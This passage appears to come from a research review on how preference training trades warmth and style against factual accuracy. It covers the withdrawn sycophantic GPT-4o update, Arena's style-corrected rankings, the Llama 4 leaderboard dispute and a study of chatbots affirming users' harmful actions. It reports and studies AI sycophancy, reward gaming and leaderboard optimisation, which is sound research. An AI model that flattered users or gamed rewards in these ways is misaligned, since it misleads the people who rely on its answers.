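$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rubric}}$$

but a confirmed violation of a criterion for avoiding a known pitfall removes the credit from both terms. Applied to the coughing question, such a veto would stop any amount of warmth from making up for the false claim.

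How well a rubric works depends on the judge model that applies it. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for "vacuous credit" by removing the evidence that a criterion requires from an answer and checking whether the judge still counts the criterion as met. If it does, training can reward an answer that only looks complete.

### Matching style to the request

Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PolyAlign*, set different style targets for different kinds of text, rather than using a single weight for style as if the same style suited every request. They grouped English and Chinese text by language, type of response, length, and whether it came from a longer conversation, then recorded the normal range of various linguistic features in human answers for each group. A short reply in a casual chat therefore has a different target from a long explanation.

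They changed both training stages. In SFT, every group had equal total weight, so common kinds of request did not dominate. In preference training, they added a style term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big[\,p\, s(y_w) + (1-p)\, s(y_l)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ estimates how far an answer falls outside the human range for its group, and $p$ rises as the model favours the winning answer $y_w$ more strongly over the losing one $y_l$. The two parts of the loss agree when the winner is also closer to human style and conflict when the loser is closer. The weight of the style term is set by $\lambda$.

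Four people rated each English answer from 1 to 5, using 100 prompts. They also tried to identify the kind of situation that an answer belonged to without being told:

| Training | Usefulness | Naturalness | Situation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 3.80 | 51.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.20 | 3.10 | 47.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 4.40 | 4.50 | 64.2% |
| SFT with equal weight per group | 4.60 | 4.75 | 78.3% |
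| DPO with the style term | 4.70 | 4.85 | 81.7% |

The last model easily beats ordinary DPO but is only slightly better than SFT with equal weights, so most of the benefit seems to come from balancing the groups. The style term was also less reliable. In Chinese, it left two of the four models writing far outside the human range, which Sai Teja and colleagues attribute to errors in the model that estimates $s$.

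Answers also shared more words with reference answers than after ordinary DPO, in all eight combinations of model and language. This may reflect better content, but matching the usual length and phrasing of human answers would also raise the overlap, so the experiment does not show that the answers became more accurate. It does show that style can vary with the request without making answers less useful, at least in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

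### Warmth together with checked facts

Several teams have trained models with rewards for empathy, but these rewards generally lack a fact check. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a reward for empathy with one for sounding human. *Empathy-R1* (2025), on mental-health support, combines a reward for following the required format with one for empathetic and relevant answers. Rewards like these would not directly favour the warm, correct answer about coughing over the warm, incorrect one.

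*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that changes during a conversation. The reward first prioritizes acknowledging feelings, then understanding the problem, and finally helping with the next step. These priorities are all forms of empathy, but the same approach could increase the weight on accuracy when a distressed user asks a factual question.

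The reinforcement-learning run by Shi and colleagues comes closest to rewarding style and accuracy separately, but its reward included no fact check, and accuracy was only one of five qualities in the general rating. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a strong reward for fact-checked accuracy would do.

A direct test would be to train separate copies of the same model, one rewarded for warmth, one for checked accuracy, and several for different weighted sums of the two. Measuring the warmth and free-text accuracy of each copy would trace the Pareto frontier between them. Including test prompts in which users state false beliefs would show whether a model had learned to correct people kindly or only to be warm when it agrees.

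### Weights, checkers and questions without an answer key

Separate rewards make the trade-off between style and accuracy explicit, but researchers still have to choose the weights. In Chen and colleagues' reward, a more relevant answer was worth 10 percentage points of precision with $\mu = 0.1$. Doubling the number of true claims was worth about 0.7 points of precision with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 7 points with $\lambda = 0.1$. They found suitable values by trial and consider two of the settings reasonable, depending on how much detail a reader wants.

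The choice becomes harder as the number of rewards grows. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides accuracy into three parts: including facts the original model knew, getting those facts right, and avoiding false claims about anything else. Its formula gives these parts weights that add up to 1, then adds three further rewards. The effect of a reward also depends on how much its scores vary, not just on its weight. If nearly all answers score the same for accuracy, even a large weight on accuracy has little effect.

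Errors by an automatic fact-checker can do more damage than errors by human raters. The factual reward model that Wu and colleagues trained was right about 77.8% of sentences, and it often erred when an answer rephrased a passage instead of copying it. Raters disagree, so some may catch an error that others miss, but an automatic checker may accept the same false claim every time. If that happened in the coughing example while the reward for warmth stayed the same, training with $\beta = 5$ would reduce the share of right answers from 75% to 7%, compared with 49% when human raters noticed 30% of errors.

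Human checks could reveal such failures, but Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of about $4 per long answer. Automatic checking is cheaper but still takes a lot of computing. To use the automatic checker VeriScore during training, they had to cut its time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, and they ran it on 32 high-end graphics processors.

Many requests, such as whether to leave a job or how to comfort a friend, have no answer that can be checked for accuracy. All answers to these prompts get about the same accuracy reward, so when training compares them, differences in style determine which ones the model learns from. The model uses the same parameters for factual questions, so habits it learns from giving advice and emotional support can carry over to its answers about medicine or history. Checking facts only on factual prompts may therefore fail to protect accuracy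 unless those prompts appear throughout training and some come from users who are upset, mistaken or both.

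## What deployed chatbots and public leaderboards show

Companies that run public chatbots combine many rewards in training and collect reactions from millions of users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had pleased users in trials but turned out to flatter them and encourage impulsive decisions. Voters on a public leaderboard favour long, cheerful answers, and people in experiments trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. Few of these records measure factual accuracy.

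### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

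OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. It wrote that the update had aimed to improve the model's default personality and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but it gave few details of the training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May.

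According to the second account, OpenAI updates the model by SFT on example answers, then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's published guidelines, and are liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which carries over information from earlier conversations.

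OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made some cases worse, though the company had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general.

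A small change in the reward weights can be enough to make training favor false agreement over correction. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above a false agreement, while the reward from user ratings scores the agreement 3 points higher. If the two rewards are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.2 points, but at 0.7 and 0.3 the agreement leads by the same amount. If the model initially gave both answers equally often, training with $\beta = 5$ would raise the share of corrections to 73% with the first weights and cut it to 27% with the second.

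OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it anyway, a decision it later described as wrong. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured success partly by the same thumbs ratings, so both the training and the test would favour agreement if users did.

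Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try new versions early, and to publish known limitations with each update. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. Both accounts appeared within a week of the withdrawal, too early to show whether these measures worked.

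Some outsiders drew firmer conclusions than OpenAI did. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI blamed "overtraining" on user ratings, but OpenAI described those ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed. The article also says testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, while OpenAI said only that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

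MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* points to commentators who had found a change in the system prompt that may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's accounts mention the system prompt only as part of the remedy and give no error rates for the old and new versions. The episode is therefore evidence that agreement and flattery increased, but it does not show how much factual accuracy changed.

### How a leaderboard of votes rewards style

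Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by the kind of judgment that OpenAI relied on in its A/B test. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. The site then scores each model with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes. Correct answers and attractive layouts both raise a model's score if they win votes.

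In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, which surprised people who expected the leaderboard to measure peak ability. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals aren't a matter of style, since they leave the user without an answer.

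LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced a statistical correction that August. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ is the score of the model that wrote answer A, and $f_k(A)$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in that answer. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the scores $s$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together, so a win raises a model's score less when the length of its answer would have predicted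 that win.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with a one-unit advantage on the normalized length scale would have a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS corrected only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

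These are some of the models' overall ranks with and without the correction. Several models tied for sixth place:

| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

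Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o-mini fell five, while Claude 3 Opus rose six. The announcement says Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. It rose from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

The corrected ranks still measure substance imperfectly, because the correction could take away credit that a model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with real quality, for example when an answer to a hard problem sets out its reasoning. Randomized trials that varied length and formatting would separate their effects from those of quality, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

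Arena still corrects for style, but it has adjusted its method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for answers based on web search in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it also began correcting some votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

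### Tone and unnoticed errors

The 2024 correction does not adjust for warmth. In April 2025, Arena tested an extended version that also counted emojis and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke.

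Adding tone and emojis to the correction raised Claude 3.7 and lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4. But these data are observational too. Cheerful answers may also be more helpful or more agreeable to the user's views, so the 64% doesn't measure the effect of cheerfulness alone.

Correcting for style cannot make up for errors that voters miss. In the coughing example, the warm, wrong answer and the plain, right one are nearly the same length and have no formatting, so the original correction would barely affect a vote between them. If most voters choose the wrong answer, the model that wrote it gets almost full credit. Correcting for tone would remove some of that credit, but the accurate model would still lack the advantage it would have had if voters had noticed the error.

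Arena has since added rankings that depend less on votes. One, launched in June 2026, uses signals from longer tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files. Another, the Alignment Index of October 2026, tracks failures such as false attribution and claiming to have finished incomplete work. These rankings are closer to tests of honesty, but they measure how reliably a model carries out tasks more than how accurately it answers factual questions.

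### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, but that score was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model.

Arena, then called LMArena, responded in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site changed its policies, added the public version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these contests, with frequent emoticons.

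The public version did much worse. AINews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Despite its harsh headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had submitted the model under a name containing "Experimental". The dispute was mainly about disclosure, since readers of the announcement could easily assume the score belonged to the model they could download.

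For training decisions, the gap between the two versions matters more than who was at fault. It suggests that tuning for human preference can greatly raise a model's rank. The versions may have differed in other ways, however, so the gap does not show how much of the gain came from style. The votes also do not establish which version was more accurate.

Votes can influence a chatbot even if its developer never trains on them. Companies test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and Arena presents this as a way for the public to influence which versions go forward. Picking the version with the most votes is like best-of-N sampling, but with models instead of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that relying heavily on one leaderboard may lead companies to overfit to it without making real progress.

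### Whether chatbots take the user's side

Leaderboard votes cover every kind of request, from programming to jokes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked only at personal advice and conduct in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. A language model judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do.

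The prompts came in three sets. The first had 3,027 general requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and in every case the community had decided that the poster had. The third had 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

Models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford University (2026) explains that this figure combines the first two sets, general advice and Reddit posts. On general advice, the models' rate was 48% above a human rate of 39%, and on the Reddit posts it was 51% against a human rate of zero. The combined figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since no relative increase over zero is possible and 49 is close to the average of 48 and 51. If so, models affirmed the user in about 87% of the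 general cases. They also affirmed 47% of the harmful actions, for which the study gives no human rate.

These percentages leave out answers that neither affirmed nor rejected the user's action. For general advice, the typical model did one or the other in only 885 of more than 3,000 answers. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. Even so, the models contradicted a clear consensus about half the time, which is a substantial bias towards the user.

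Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which most people would blame them, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI system. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

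The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, in points on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
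| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred and trusted the replies that made them less willing to apologize. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one. If a developer used such quality ratings as a reward, training would favour taking the user's side. That fits OpenAI's experience and the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena votes. Cheng and colleagues think that training for user satisfaction has probably already shifted models this way, but they did not train any.

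A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how highly they rated the reply. It significantly affected only how much agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity. This seems to conflict with Arena's finding that positive answers win votes, but Arena's visitors see two answers side by side, which makes a difference in tone easier to notice. Some of the positive answers may also have won because they agreed with the visitor. In this experiment, the researchers varied tone and agreement separately, and agreement had the larger effect.

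The study measures social agreement, not factual error. There is no reference answer for whether someone treated a friend badly, and a model can support the user's conduct while getting every fact right. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but validates the user. The results are therefore not evidence that preference training makes models worse at medicine or history.

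The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often interpreted neutral replies as support. The effects are differences between approving and disapproving replies, so some of them may come from people's dislike of criticism.

### Newer models and published guidelines

The models in that study are no longer the latest, and there is much less evidence about their successors. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed what developers, researchers and users had published about current models by 1 October 2026, and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases.

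The clearest figure on sycophancy comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Anthropic defines sycophancy as excessive praise, agreement or contrition that the user did not ask for, so its measure covers tone as well as substance. In about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The improvement is small, and Anthropic measured it with its own test. In the *FIGS* tests, a prompt that put accuracy first made newer models less sycophantic, which suggests that they still have room to improve.

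Evidence on style is mostly anecdotal. Wu and colleagues quote some users who find Opus 5.5 clearer than its predecessor and one who complains that the dense prose of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes more effort to read. In its model reports, Google assesses tone only in refusals. None of these sources includes a matched test of factual accuracy, so they do not establish that recent models have improved in both tone and accuracy.

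OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. An earlier version set a default conversational style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five underlying values, two of which bear directly on tone and accuracy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and the other, care, includes attending to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on.

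The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style. A model should instead infer a suitable tone from the situation, which is more flexible than a fixed default but harder to test. The requirement to be open about uncertainty may conflict with preference data, since raters and reward models tend to penalize hedging.

OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI has begun to measure how well models follow the guidelines. *Introducing Model Spec Evals*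 (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests, which cover honesty, factuality, personality and style, among other subjects.

Even a clear improvement from one model to the next would not show what preference training contributed, because a company may change the pretraining data, SFT examples, rewards and system prompt all at once. Leaderboards compare models from different developers, which differ even more. OpenAI could separate some of the causes, because it tests many adjustments individually before combining them, but its accounts of the GPT-4o update give no results for the individual changes. Those results might not have predicted the combined effect anyway, since each change had looked beneficial on its own.
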